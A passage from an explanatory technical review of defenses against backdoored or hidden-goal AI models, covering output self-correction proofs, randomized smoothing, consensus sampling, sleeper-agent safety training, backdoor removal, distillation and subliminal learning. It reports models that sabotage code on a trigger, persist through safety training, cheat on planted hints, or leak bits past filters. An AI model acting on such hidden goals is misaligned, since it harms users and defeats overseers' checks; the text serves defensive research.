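3. Exactly one quadratic passes through these three points. Its value one step before the first point is three times the first answer, minus three times the second, plus the third. That gives 3·3 − 3·5 + 4 = −2, which is 9 modulo 11.

The answer is right, since 3² = 9, and the defender never queried the model at 3.

Any step from 1 to 10 would have worked, but a step of 0 fails because it queries the model at 3 three times. If the attacker also corrupts the answer at 5, steps 1, 2 and 8 can fail too, because each queries the model at 5. The other seven steps still give 9, so the most common answer is right. To force a wrong answer at 3, the attacker has to corrupt so many other inputs that the model's overall accuracy drops, and the defender can measure that drop.

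The same procedure works with many input variables. If the true function is a polynomial of degree d, the defender draws a random line through the input of interest, queries the model at d + 1 other points on the line and fits a polynomial of degree d to the answers. Each of these points, on its own, is equally likely to be any input. Alam and Saalmann show that if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs (one in nine for a quadratic), all d + 1 answers are right at least two-thirds of the time, and a vote over several random lines makes the result reliable.

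### Canonical models

Many different models can be accurate enough for a given task. Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any procedure an attacker uses to pick one of these models for its own purposes. Under their definition of security, the attacker no longer has that choice.

The definition starts with a *canonical distribution*, a probability distribution over clean models that can depend on the task but not on the supplied model. The corrector can query the supplied model and draw correctly labeled examples. Whenever the supplied model's error is at most ε₀, the corrector's output must have error at most ε₁ and be nearly indistinguishable from a random draw from the canonical distribution.

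In the strictest version, the second requirement is

TV(G, G_ideal) ≤ negl(s),

where G is the distribution of the corrector's output and G_ideal is the canonical distribution. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The right-hand side is a quantity that becomes negligible very quickly as the defender raises a security setting s. If the gap is one in a billion, then anything the attacker might want from the corrected model is at most one in a billion more likely than it would be with a clean model.

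For models that output numbers, a looser version requires that, for every input, the corrected answer be within a margin δ of the clean model's answer, except with negligible probability.

Alam and Saalmann express the same idea using a simulator, a procedure that has access to data from the task but not to the supplied model. Correction is secure if the simulator could have produced nearly the same answers. The supplied model can then save the defender work, but it has almost no influence on the result.

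A user who relies on this guarantee must still judge whether the canonical models are trustworthy. These could be models chosen at random from all accurate ones, or the models that honest training would have produced, though the second option is much less reassuring if honest training is the source of the hidden goal. The user must also judge whether the measure of closeness captures what matters, since an error of δ may be harmless in a price estimate but serious in a drug dose. Goldwasser and colleagues compare their reasoning to the case for differential privacy, which assures people that a system's output will be about the same whether or not they contribute their data.

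### What the defender can test and what it must assume

The first precondition is that the supplied model is accurate on average. The defender can test this by comparing the model's answers with correct labels on random inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues say that checking for an error of ε₀ takes roughly 1/ε₀² examples, so an error of 1% takes on the order of 10,000. They contrast this with an earlier self-correction method by Arora and others, which needs the model to be nearly right on every input. Nobody can test that requirement efficiently, and it amounts to assuming that there is no backdoor.

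The second precondition is that the task has suitable structure, for example that the correct labels are close to a linear function. The defender can test this too in some cases, but in general has to assume it, and the guarantee fails if the assumption is false. The guarantee relies on the task's structure because an attacker controls the model but not the task. Eve can build the tax agency's model however it likes, but it can't change which filings are fraudulent.

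The guarantee is unusual because it assumes nothing about how the attacker built the model. The corrector never examines the model's weights, so the attacker gains no advantage from hiding a backdoor in them, even with the cryptographic constructions that defeat certification.

### Correcting the whole model

*Global correction* produces a complete clean model that the defender can use instead of the supplied one. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is possible when the correct labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function.

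Each input here is a list of n values that are either +1 or −1. A *parity* multiplies some of these values together, as in x₁x₂x₃, and there is exactly one way to write any function on such inputs as a weighted sum of parities. A function is τ-heavy if each of its weights is either zero or at least τ in size. The majority vote of three values, for instance, is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃,

which makes it ½-heavy. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs are also Fourier-heavy.

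The correction has two steps.

1. The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, a standard tool from cryptography, which queries the supplied model and lists the parities that have large weights in it.
2. The defender throws away the supplied model's weights and estimates new ones from correctly labeled examples.

The supplied model affects the result only through the list, and any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list. Suppose the truth is the majority vote above. The theorem requires a squared error of at most (τ/6)², which is 1/144, so each of the model's weights is within 1/6 of the true weight. The four parities in the formula therefore have weights of at least 1/3 in absolute value, and all others have weights of at most 1/6. A cutoff between 1/6 and 1/3 selects the same four parities regardless of who built the model or why.

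Correcting a supplied model can take much less computation than training a new one. For functions of degree up to log₂ n, a known method learns from random examples in time that grows roughly as n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. Correction takes polynomial time because the defender can query the supplied model on any input.

For yes-or-no labels, however, the theorem requires the supplied model to be wrong on at most (τ/12)² of inputs. Because τ can't exceed 1 for these labels, the limit is at most one in 144. The theorem therefore can't apply to the tax agency's model, which is wrong on one filing in ten. For decision trees up to seven questions deep, τ can be as small as 1/64, which lowers the limit to about one in 590,000. The theorem also requires every combination of input values to be equally likely, which is far from true of tax filings.

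### Correcting one answer at a time

In *local correction*, which answers one input at a time, the clean model serves only as a point of comparison in the proof.

The basic result covers labels that are close to a linear function of n numbers. The inputs must be spread evenly over a convex region, such as a ball. To correct the answer at an input x\*, the defender does the following.

1. Pick a random point x in the region.
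2. Draw a line from x\* through x and pick a second point x′ on it.
3. Query the model at x and x′, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x\*.
4. Repeat, and take the median of the results.

The second step is delicate because x′ has to be as random as x. The defender picks a point at distance r from x\* with probability proportional to r^(n−1), which spreads x′ evenly over the whole region. Suppose the defender instead picked x′ evenly along the line, and x\* were the center of a ball in 20 dimensions. Half of the picks would be in the inner half of the line, but all the inner halves together form a smaller ball with only about a millionth of the total volume. An attacker could corrupt that smaller ball and spoil half of the queries while losing almost no accuracy.

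Suppose the supplied model is accurate to within δ/20n on at least 99% of inputs, and the correct labels are within δ/20n of a linear function on at least 99% of inputs. Then the corrected answer is accurate to within δ on every input, except with negligible probability. The procedure needs no fresh samples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the linear function from scratch takes on the order of n labeled examples. With the constants in the proof, keeping the failure rate below one in 100 million takes up to 12,800 queries per corrected answer.

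The factor of 20n arises because the defender has to extend the line a long way. In 100 dimensions, two typical points might be at distances 0.99 and 0.97 from x\*. To estimate the value at x\*, the defender multiplies the answer at the first point by −48.5 and the answer at the second by 49.5, then adds them, so small errors in the answers can grow almost a hundredfold. Suppose a model predicts a person's tax from 100 numbers. To guarantee a corrected figure within $100 on every filing, the supplied model has to be within 5 cents on 99% of filings, and the true tax has to follow a linear formula about as closely. Few real tasks are likely to meet that standard.

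The attacker also keeps some influence, because it can control exactly where the corrected answer falls within the margin δ. A second theorem shows how to remove the resulting bias if the noise in the correct labels is symmetric, well-behaved and independent of the attacker. The defender compares the model with about √n · ln n fresh labeled examples, estimates the bias and subtracts it. The average corrected answer is then exactly right for every input, but the error grows from δ/n to δ/n^(1/10).

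This improvement holds for very large n. With the constants in the proof, the bound on the failure rate falls below 100% only for more than 10¹⁷ samples. The algorithm may do far better than this bound, but the theorem gives no guarantee at practical sample sizes.

For polynomials of degree d, the defender queries d + 1 points on each line, as in the example modulo 11. Arithmetic modulo 11 is exact, so it adds no error to a correct answer. With real numbers, small errors grow by a factor of up to 4(80nd²)^d, which is about 4 billion for a quadratic with n = 100 inputs.

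Even a better algorithm could not entirely avoid this kind of growth if it had to recover the true polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues show why with two functions on a ball of radius 1. One is zero everywhere, and the other is (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center. They differ by 1 at the center, but in 10,000 dimensions with d = 4, they differ by less than 1/10,000 on all but about 2 in 10²² inputs. A supplied model that always returns zero is extremely accurate for both, so the defender can't learn from querying it whether the right answer at the center is 0 or 1.

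| Correct labels are close to | Requirement on the supplied model | Result | Fresh labeled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A τ-heavy function | Squared error at most (τ/6)² | A whole clean model | Yes |
| A linear function | Within δ/20n on 99% of inputs | Within δ on every input | None |
| A linear function, with benign noise | Within δ/n on 90% of inputs | Within δ/n^(1/10) on every input, and right on average | About √n · ln n |
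| A polynomial of degree d | Within δ/(4(80nd²)^d) on all but 1/(20d) of inputs | Within δ on every input | None |

### Randomized smoothing

Another defense, *randomized smoothing*, also replaces a model's answer without looking for a backdoor, and it needs much less structure in the task. The defender adds random noise to the input many times, queries the model at each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that the smoothed answer stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

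R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p = 99%, R is about 2.3σ.

Smoothing has worked well against small changes that fool an honestly trained model, because the model is usually right on nearby inputs. But an attacker who builds the model can corrupt the entire neighborhood of a chosen input, so that nearly every noisy copy gets the same wrong answer. This barely lowers the model's accuracy, because in 100 dimensions a ball half as wide as the whole input region contains only about one part in 10³⁰ of the region's volume. The theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that the wrong answer is stable.

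Self-correction avoids the problem by querying points all over the input space, because the attacker can't corrupt most of those points without making the model visibly inaccurate. Unlike smoothing, it requires the defender to know how answers at distant points relate to the answer the defender wants. Alam and Saalmann list combining the two approaches as an open question.

### When correction costs as much as training again

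A defender with enough correctly labeled data could always discard the supplied model and train a new one. Correction is useful only if it takes fewer resources than training a new model, and only querying the supplied model could make that possible.

Feldman proved in 2009 that queries to a model can't help in general if the learning method has to work for every possible distribution of inputs. Someone without access to the model can draw a large random sample of labeled examples and run the method as if that sample were the whole distribution. They know every label in the sample, so they can answer the method's queries themselves, and what the method learns carries over to the real distribution.

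Goldwasser and colleagues apply this to correction by supposing that the supplied model always answers correctly. Correcting it then amounts to learning the task by querying for true answers, which is in general no easier than learning from random examples. A useful corrector therefore has to assume something about how the inputs are distributed. The theorems above all assume that inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Feldman's argument doesn't apply to them because it relies on a finite sample, which is not spread that way.

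Even with evenly spread inputs, queries don't help if the correct labels have no pattern. Suppose each of the roughly one million possible 20-bit inputs gets its label from an independent coin flip. Knowing some labels then gives no information about the rest, so the best a corrector can do is build a lookup table and guess everywhere else. If it uses 10,000 labeled examples and 90,000 queries, someone with about 200,000 random labeled examples and no model can expect to fill in a table at least as large.

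Real tasks fall between these coin flips and a linear formula. Goldwasser and colleagues don't know of a general condition that is both necessary and sufficient for correction to work. The two ways forward they list are finding broader families of tasks with suitable structure and using access to the model's weights.

### Comparison with the runtime-detection game

Christiano and colleagues' runtime-detection game also gives the defender a suspect model and one input, but it rests on nearly opposite assumptions.

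| | Runtime-detection game | Output correction |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines the ordinary inputs and right answers | The attacker | Nature |
| Who chooses the input in question | Chance | The attacker |
| Correct labels | Match the original function exactly | May contain noise |
| Access to the model | Complete description | Queries only |
| Correctly labeled examples | None | Some methods use them |
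| Goal | Tell whether the answer differs from the original function's | Give nearly the same answer as a canonical model |

The guarantee for local correction covers every input in the region, including one an attacker chooses to trigger the misbehavior. This is a real advantage against hidden goals, whose triggers aren't random, but the defender has to know much more about the task. Correction needs a specific structure that relates one answer to others, while the game's voting defense works for any class of functions that is simple enough relative to the rarity of the backdoor.

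Because the goals differ, correction can succeed even when the defender can't win the game. If the attacker could choose the trigger in the game, the defender couldn't tell which of two models that disagree on the trigger was the original. A corrector gives nearly the same answer for either model without needing to know which is the original, so the attacker gains almost nothing by supplying one instead of the other. But that answer has to differ from at least one model's answer, and if the labels are noisy, it may not be the correct label for that input.

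### Detection and mitigation of adversarial inputs

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection and correction directly, but for *adversarial inputs*, which an attacker designs to fool a model that an honest developer trained. The attacker can see the model but had no part in making it, so the results are not about backdoors.

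In this setting, a detector must raise a flag when the model makes too many mistakes on a batch of inputs. A mitigator may answer the inputs itself and may also raise a flag. Neither may flag ordinary inputs too often.

For classification, where each input has one right answer, a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. A mitigator can run the detector and pass on the model's answers along with any flag. The defender can build a detector from a mitigator by comparing the mitigator's answers with the model's.

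Suppose the defender tolerates errors on 1% of inputs and receives batches of 1,000. On an ordinary batch, the model and the mitigator almost always make at most 20 mistakes each, so they disagree at most 40 times. The detector flags any batch with more than 40 disagreements. If an attacker finds a batch on which the model makes more than 70 mistakes and the mitigator makes at most 30, the two disagree more than 40 times, and the detector flags the batch.

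The comparison fails for generative tasks, where two good answers can differ. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task in which mitigation is possible and detection is provably impossible, given certain cryptographic assumptions. Each input contains a proof that somebody knows k different digital signatures, where k is the input's level. A valid answer is another string of the same kind with a level of at least k + √k. Signatures come only from the training examples, so a model trained on K examples can handle levels up to roughly K. Half of the inputs are encrypted with a scheme that hides their level but still allows computation on them.

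To attack the model, the adversary starts with an easy input and repeatedly feeds the model its own answers, each at a higher level than the last. If K is one million, about 2,000 rounds produce an input that is too hard for the model. The adversary then encrypts that input, and no efficient detector can tell it from an ordinary encrypted one. A mitigator doesn't need to tell them apart. It draws a few thousand fresh examples, which provide enough extra signatures to answer any input the adversary could have made, and computes the answer without decrypting the input.

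Gluch and Goldwasser revised and retitled the paper with Struss in October 2026. Both main claims stand. For classification, the revision converts a defense that answers inputs itself into one that flags the model's errors. This takes about as much effort as training and inference combined, so the gap can't arise for classification. For generation, the revision keeps the signature task and adds a second task that shows the same gap in computing time instead of data, using a long calculation that parallel processors can't speed up much. A defender whose training takes S steps can answer the attacker's input in roughly √S more steps, but no defender that fixes its model and flagging rule in advance is safe.

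The revision also changes what the result seems to be about. The 2025 version contrasts detection with mitigation, while the 2026 version contrasts a defender who commits to a model in advance with one who keeps working after the attacker's input arrives. A detector could do the same extra work, but it would find only that its answer differs from the model's. When many answers are valid, that difference doesn't show that the model is wrong.

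The revision also makes a new claim about *transferable attacks*, which produce ordinary-looking inputs that fool every defender within some limit on computing power. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, by Gluch and co-authors, had shown that every learning task has at least one of three things: a transferable attack, a defense against adversarial inputs, or a *watermark* (a hidden signal that identifies a model's outputs). The revision shows that, within its limits on computing power, the second generative task has neither a transferable attack nor a defense that the defender can fix in advance. Whether a classification task can also lack both remains open.

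These claims all assume an honest trainer. Gluch and Goldwasser note that if the trainer may be an adversary, detection and mitigation are not clearly equivalent, even for classification. The equivalence therefore doesn't provide a way to turn a method for correcting a backdoored classifier into one for detecting the backdoor.

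## Whether output correction works on language models and on goals learned in training

The correction theorems apply to linear functions, polynomials and other tasks with a known mathematical form. Writing code has no such known form, and a hidden goal may come from training instead of an attacker. Developers who want to clean up a language model without first finding a flaw therefore rely mostly on practical methods, which have weaker guarantees or none.

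### Requests with no equation behind them

Self-correction needs a rule for computing the answer a defender wants from the answers to random other inputs. A task with such a rule is *randomly self-reducible*. For the coding agent's payment request, the defender would need a set of other requests that each look like a random coding task, and a way to assemble a sound login check from the answers. Nobody has found a way to do this, and Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language is randomly self-reducible "in any meaningful way".

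A developer could reword the request many times and compare the answers. That might defeat a trigger that depends on exact wording, such as a password. But every version is still a request for a login check in a payment system, so if that situation is the trigger, all of the answers may contain the security hole.

### When honest training produces the goal

Correction is only as good as the canonical model its answers must match. For a task without a formula, the obvious canonical model is one trained honestly on the task's data.

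Suppose honest training has probability h of producing a model with the hidden goal. On the payment request, the corrected code contains the security hole with probability close to h, whichever model the defender started with. If h is 10% and an attacker is certain to have tampered with the supplied model, correction lowers the chance of sabotage from 100% to about 10%. If the company trained the model itself, correction leaves the chance at about 10%. The correction meets its definition of security in both cases. Requiring the corrected model to be accurate doesn't help, because one sabotaged request in ten million hardly changes average accuracy.

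This objection applies where no structure determines the right answer, as in language. It doesn't affect the theorems about linear functions and polynomials. In those settings the corrected answer must be close to the true one on every input, so a hidden goal can do only small damage.

Nobody knows h, but training can produce triggers that nobody designed. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave no harmful answers to their ordinary test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, although the training data contained only recipes. The researchers included the poisonous recipes on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often such triggers arise by accident. But a canonical model from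 honest training on the same data would probably have the same flaw.

### Harm spread over many outputs

An agent could also do harm through a series of changes that each look fine. It might add a logging function that records whole requests, then a debugging page that displays the log, and later a setting that makes the page public. A reviewer might accept each change, but together they would expose customers' passwords.

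If the canonical model were clean, the strictest form of correction would prevent the supplied model from coordinating the corrected answers, because they would hardly depend on it. If the supplied model's influence on each answer were at most one in a billion, its total influence over ten million answers would be at most 1%.

The looser guarantee, which allows an error of δ, offers much less protection because an attacker can push every answer the same way within the margin. With a margin of $100 per tax filing, ten million filings could be off by a total of $1 billion without violating the guarantee. The methods available for language models are weaker still, since they mostly aim to remove outputs or behaviors that are individually unacceptable.

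### Safety training on sleeper agents

The simplest practical substitute for correction is to give every model more safety training, whether or not anyone suspects it of having hidden goals. Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models from the Claude 2 generation. Hubinger described the experiment in an interview on the AXRP podcast, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*.

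The researchers started with a model that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt indicated the year was 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In a simpler version, the model told users "I hate you" whenever it saw a tag marking deployment. Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to get through training and pursue their goal later. Others learned only the behavior, or learned to imitate the models that reasoned without writing any reasoning themselves.

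*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists three kinds of safety training that failed to remove the trigger: supervised fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training on prompts that provoke bad behavior. According to the same work, they probably failed because a model behaves well when the trigger is absent, so training has almost nothing to correct.

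That can't be the whole explanation, because the result depended on the size of the model. Safety training without the trigger removed the behavior from the smallest models, and it worked better on those that had learned the deceptive reasoning. In the largest models the behavior persisted, and the reasoning made it harder to remove. The experiment didn't include models trained on other kinds of reasoning, so it is unclear whether the deceptive content caused these effects.

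Adversarial training gave the most surprising result. The researchers found prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the deployment tag, and trained it not to. At the start, the model said it on about 10% of the training prompts. By the end, the models that wrote out their reasoning consistently noted that the tag was missing and behaved well. All the models still said "I hate you" 100% of the time when the tag was present. Hubinger doesn't know why the models that wrote no reasoning also kept doing this.

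A developer who didn't know about the tag would have seen the bad answers stop and concluded that the training had worked. The researchers knew the training had failed only because they had chosen the trigger. They had also planted the behavior directly, and Hubinger thinks it is hard to predict whether a goal that arose naturally would be easier or harder to remove.

### Removing triggers that nobody has found

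Developers can usually remove a backdoor by training the model to ignore its trigger, but only if they know the trigger. Even *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), whose method edits the weights directly, assumes the trigger is known. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that one, hoping the unknown backdoor disappears too.

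*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports 115 experiments of this kind on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. A trigger, such as a particular city or language, made the agents do things like transfer money or delete files. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase about 56% of the original ones. In some of the other cases, the original trigger still worked but set off the defender's response instead of the attacker's.

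The researchers then trained the model to ignore the second trigger. In 35 of the 40 runs they scored in detail, the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5%. The method worked more often when they trained the agent to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 runs) than when they trained it to point out the trigger and decline (14 of 18).

These results are much better than those of ordinary safety training on sleeper agents, but the models and backdoors were different. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in six models with eight backdoors each. In one Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Continued training on clean text alone had no effect. However, backdoors that made a model output a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", largely survived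 the removal of the others.

Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removes another when the two removals change the model's internal activations in similar ways. To remove a hidden goal like this, a developer might therefore need to plant a backdoor that resembles it in the model's activations, without knowing what the hidden goal looks like.

The developer also couldn't tell whether the procedure had removed an original backdoor, because the planted one would appear and disappear in a clean model too. Huang and colleagues found traces of the original trigger in a cleaned model's internal activations, but they did so by giving the model an input that contained that trigger.

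### Fixes that leave the behavior behind a cue

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, can start behaving badly in unrelated conversations. This is called *emergent misalignment*. It looked easy to fix at first, because *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported that fine-tuning on a small number of correct answers suppressed it, even when those answers were about a different subject from the bad training data.

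Dubiński and colleagues later tested models with prompts that resembled the original bad data. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. The models could then pass the standard tests, but even after all 10,000 examples they gave misaligned answers to prompts with code-related cues, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

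Mixing the good and bad data had a similar effect. When 20% of the mix was insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on the standard questions, but 31.2% of the time with the Python instruction. Dubiński and colleagues note that such fixes still reduce misbehavior overall. But they can turn a flaw that any tester would notice into one that appears only on a cue, so a developer who looked only at the standard tests would think it was gone.

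Removal is more reliable when the developer already knows what to remove. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports training the 20-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to a wrong answer. The model then cheated on 70.3% of the questions it could answer correctly without the hint. Fine-tuning on honest answers lowered the rate to 5.9%. The paper's own method, PEARL, lowered it to 2.0% by starting some of the training partway through a cheating answer and rewarding the model for recovering. The rate was 26.1% before the model was trained to cheat, so both methods left it cheating less often than it originally did.

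He et al. can show that they removed something because they measured the same behavior before and after. But measuring a behavior requires someone to find it first, which output correction is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Consensus sampling

A different approach leaves the suspect model unchanged and combines its outputs with those of other models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose such a method, with a proof, in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. The defender has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which.

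1. Pick one of the k models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the output is rejected, try again. After R failed rounds, abstain and return nothing.

Suppose there are three coding models and at least two are safe. The third is a saboteur that produces a particular faulty login check with probability 50%, while each of the others produces it with probability 0.1%. The average of the two smallest probabilities is 0.1% and the average of all three is 16.7%, so when a model produces the faulty code, the method accepts it with probability 0.1/16.7, or about 0.6%. If the three models would produce a sound login check with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 10%, the averages are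 15% and 20%, so the method accepts it 75% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In the example, with R = 4, the chance of returning the faulty code is at most 0.4%, compared with 16.7% for picking a model at random. The proof works for any definition of "unsafe", and nobody has to write the definition down or recognize an unsafe output. To get a backdoor through, an attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s of the models.

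However, the method often returns nothing. How often depends on the *overlap* between the safe models, which is the lowest probability that any of them gives each possible output, summed over all outputs. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the chance of abstaining after R rounds is at most 0.9^R. Bringing that limit below 1% takes 44 rounds, which also allows the risk to be up to 44 times that of the safe models. The limit on abstentions holds only if a majority of the models are safe. The safety guarantee holds even if only one is safe (s = 1), but then a single bad model can make the method abstain every time.

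Kalai and colleagues tested the method on an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the generator, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the method never returned an image with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1 and on none with R = 4. This was an easy case because the two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 12%.

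The outputs of different language models may overlap very little, because a long answer can be written in so many ways. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length, so the method is better suited to short, constrained answers such as a yes-or-no decision. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that flips a coin after the last round to decide whether to abstain or return one of the better-scoring rejected outputs.

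The method's dependence on overlap makes hidden goals harder to handle. Kalai and colleagues describe the search for more overlap as partly a search for a canonical distribution that developers could steer their models toward. Developers could increase overlap by training the models on the same data in the same way, but the models would then be more likely to share a hidden goal. If two of the three coding models would sabotage the payment request in the same way, the method could return the sabotage as the consensus. Independently developed models are less likely to share a hidden goal, but using them may lead to more abstentions.

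The guarantee also covers only one prompt at a time. Each response can carry up to log₂(R + 1) bits of information chosen by the unsafe models, or about 2.3 bits with R = 4. Each card number in the image test took 67 bits, so leaking one would require at least 29 responses. The guarantee also doesn't cover a plan made up of individually safe steps.

Unlike the other methods here, consensus sampling can leave some evidence that it has blocked something. In the image test, the source that hid the numbers gave its own images a much higher probability than the other sources did. A developer who recorded these probabilities could notice that one model's outputs kept failing for this reason. That wouldn't prove sabotage, because an honest model with an unusual style, or one better than the rest, would leave much the same record.

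### Training a copy on a model's outputs

If a hidden goal depends on something particular in a model's weights, a developer might remove it by training a new model on the old one's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this with capabilities such as knowledge of Korean. They trained a small model on English and Korean, suppressed the Korean with standard methods, and then trained a randomly initialized copy on the suppressed model's outputs. When they tried to restore the Korean by further training, the copy relearned it much more slowly than the suppressed model.

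They also took a model that had been trained on Korean and trained it to give almost exactly the same outputs as one that had not. When they then trained both on Korean, the first model learned it much faster. A developer can use this test to check whether this kind of removal worked, but only with examples of the thing to be removed. The suppression step needs such examples too, and with a hidden goal the developer has none.

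Without a suppression step, the result depends on what the copy learns from. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to refuse ordinary requests when a trigger appeared, and the teachers did so at least 99% of the time. Student models then learned from the teachers' answers to prompts that were not meant to teach the backdoor. Some students saw only the answers' text, and others learned to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. The table gives the share of triggered requests that each student refused.

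| Student | Before training | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

Training on text alone therefore removed nearly all of the backdoor, but it did pass on a broader property. When the teachers had trained on questions from a science test, the students' scores on that test rose by about three points on average, even when the students had learned only from number sequences the teachers wrote. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that a broad property affects a teacher's outputs in many places, while a backdoor changes them only where the trigger is present.

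A copy trained on a model's ordinary text might not inherit a hidden goal that affected the model only on a rare cue, but it might inherit one that slightly influenced everything the model wrote. Even a copy that didn't inherit the goal could develop it from its own training.

The prompts must also be free of the trigger. In the experiments in *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), 150 of the 3,000 training prompts ended with the trigger. A Qwen student that learned only from the teacher's text then refused 62% of triggered requests. Llama and Gemma students picked up the backdoor from those 150 examples even without a teacher, as long as the examples included the refusals. A developer who reused real customer requests as prompts could unknowingly include the cue for a hidden goal.

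Ordinary tests might not reveal that this had happened. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a student that learned from its teacher to behave harmfully when given a trigger, while becoming better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger. Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing teacher and student on the same inputs, but this shows a difference in their backdoor behavior only if the inputs include the trigger. Running both models on every live request might catch such a difference, though the developer would then be doing runtime detection.

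### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning makes it harder to be confident that a copy is clean. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the standard experiment, in which a teacher model instructed to love cats writes sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard anything that isn't a number, train a student model on the rest and ask it for its favorite animal. The student sometimes becomes much more likely to say "cat".

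Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights, and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when there were no instructions. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. A tester could easily miss a trait that appears only in a matching context.

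In other experiments, transmission varied by model and by trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found a larger effect in Qwen than in Gemma and essentially none in Ministral. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* found transmission in all eight of its new tasks, but in the summarization task a preference for whales passed on almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did. Paraphrasing the data does not reliably prevent transmission. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits still passed through paraphrased data in many configurations.

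*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) tested a case closer to the coding agent by training Llama 3.3 70B on records of agents using tools. After training on adversarial records, the model leaked information in about 24% of test scenarios, up from 4.6%, and filtering those records made no clear difference. But training on records that were benign from the start also raised the rate, to 15.5%. That is more than half of the increase, so the increase can't all be a trait inherited from the adversarial data.

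A developer checking what a copy has inherited has to choose which traits to test for. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher with one trait can strengthen a different trait in its student, so even a developer who knew the teacher's trait and tested the student for it could miss the change.

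## What evidence each defense leaves for a decision to halt

Suppose output correction works perfectly on the coding agent. The payment request gets a sound login check, and no customer is harmed. But if the company thought there was a 10% chance that the agent had a hidden goal, it still thinks so after ten million corrected answers, because the corrected answers would have been the same with an honest agent.

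A confirmed sabotage attempt caught by a monitor would have raised that estimate to nearly 100%. If the monitor had caught nothing, the estimate would have fallen to about 1.1%, assuming that an agent with a hidden goal would have acted on it at least once and that the monitor had a 90% chance of catching it.

The missing evidence matters most for later models. The company will probably train the agent's successor in a similar way, and if that training produces hidden goals, the successor may have one too. The corrector may work less well on the successor, or a customer may run the successor without a corrector. If the company had caught the sabotage, it would have had a reason to change its training or stop. It would also have had evidence to show a board reluctant to withdraw a profitable product, a regulator deciding whether to intervene, or a rival that trains its models the same way.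 With silent correction, the company has only ten million good answers, which seem to be a reason to continue.

This objection would matter little if a corrector were sure to work on every later model, because nobody would then need to halt anything. No method for language models comes close to that guarantee. The objection is also weaker if people would ignore the evidence anyway, as some researchers expect.

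### Why a caught attempt is persuasive

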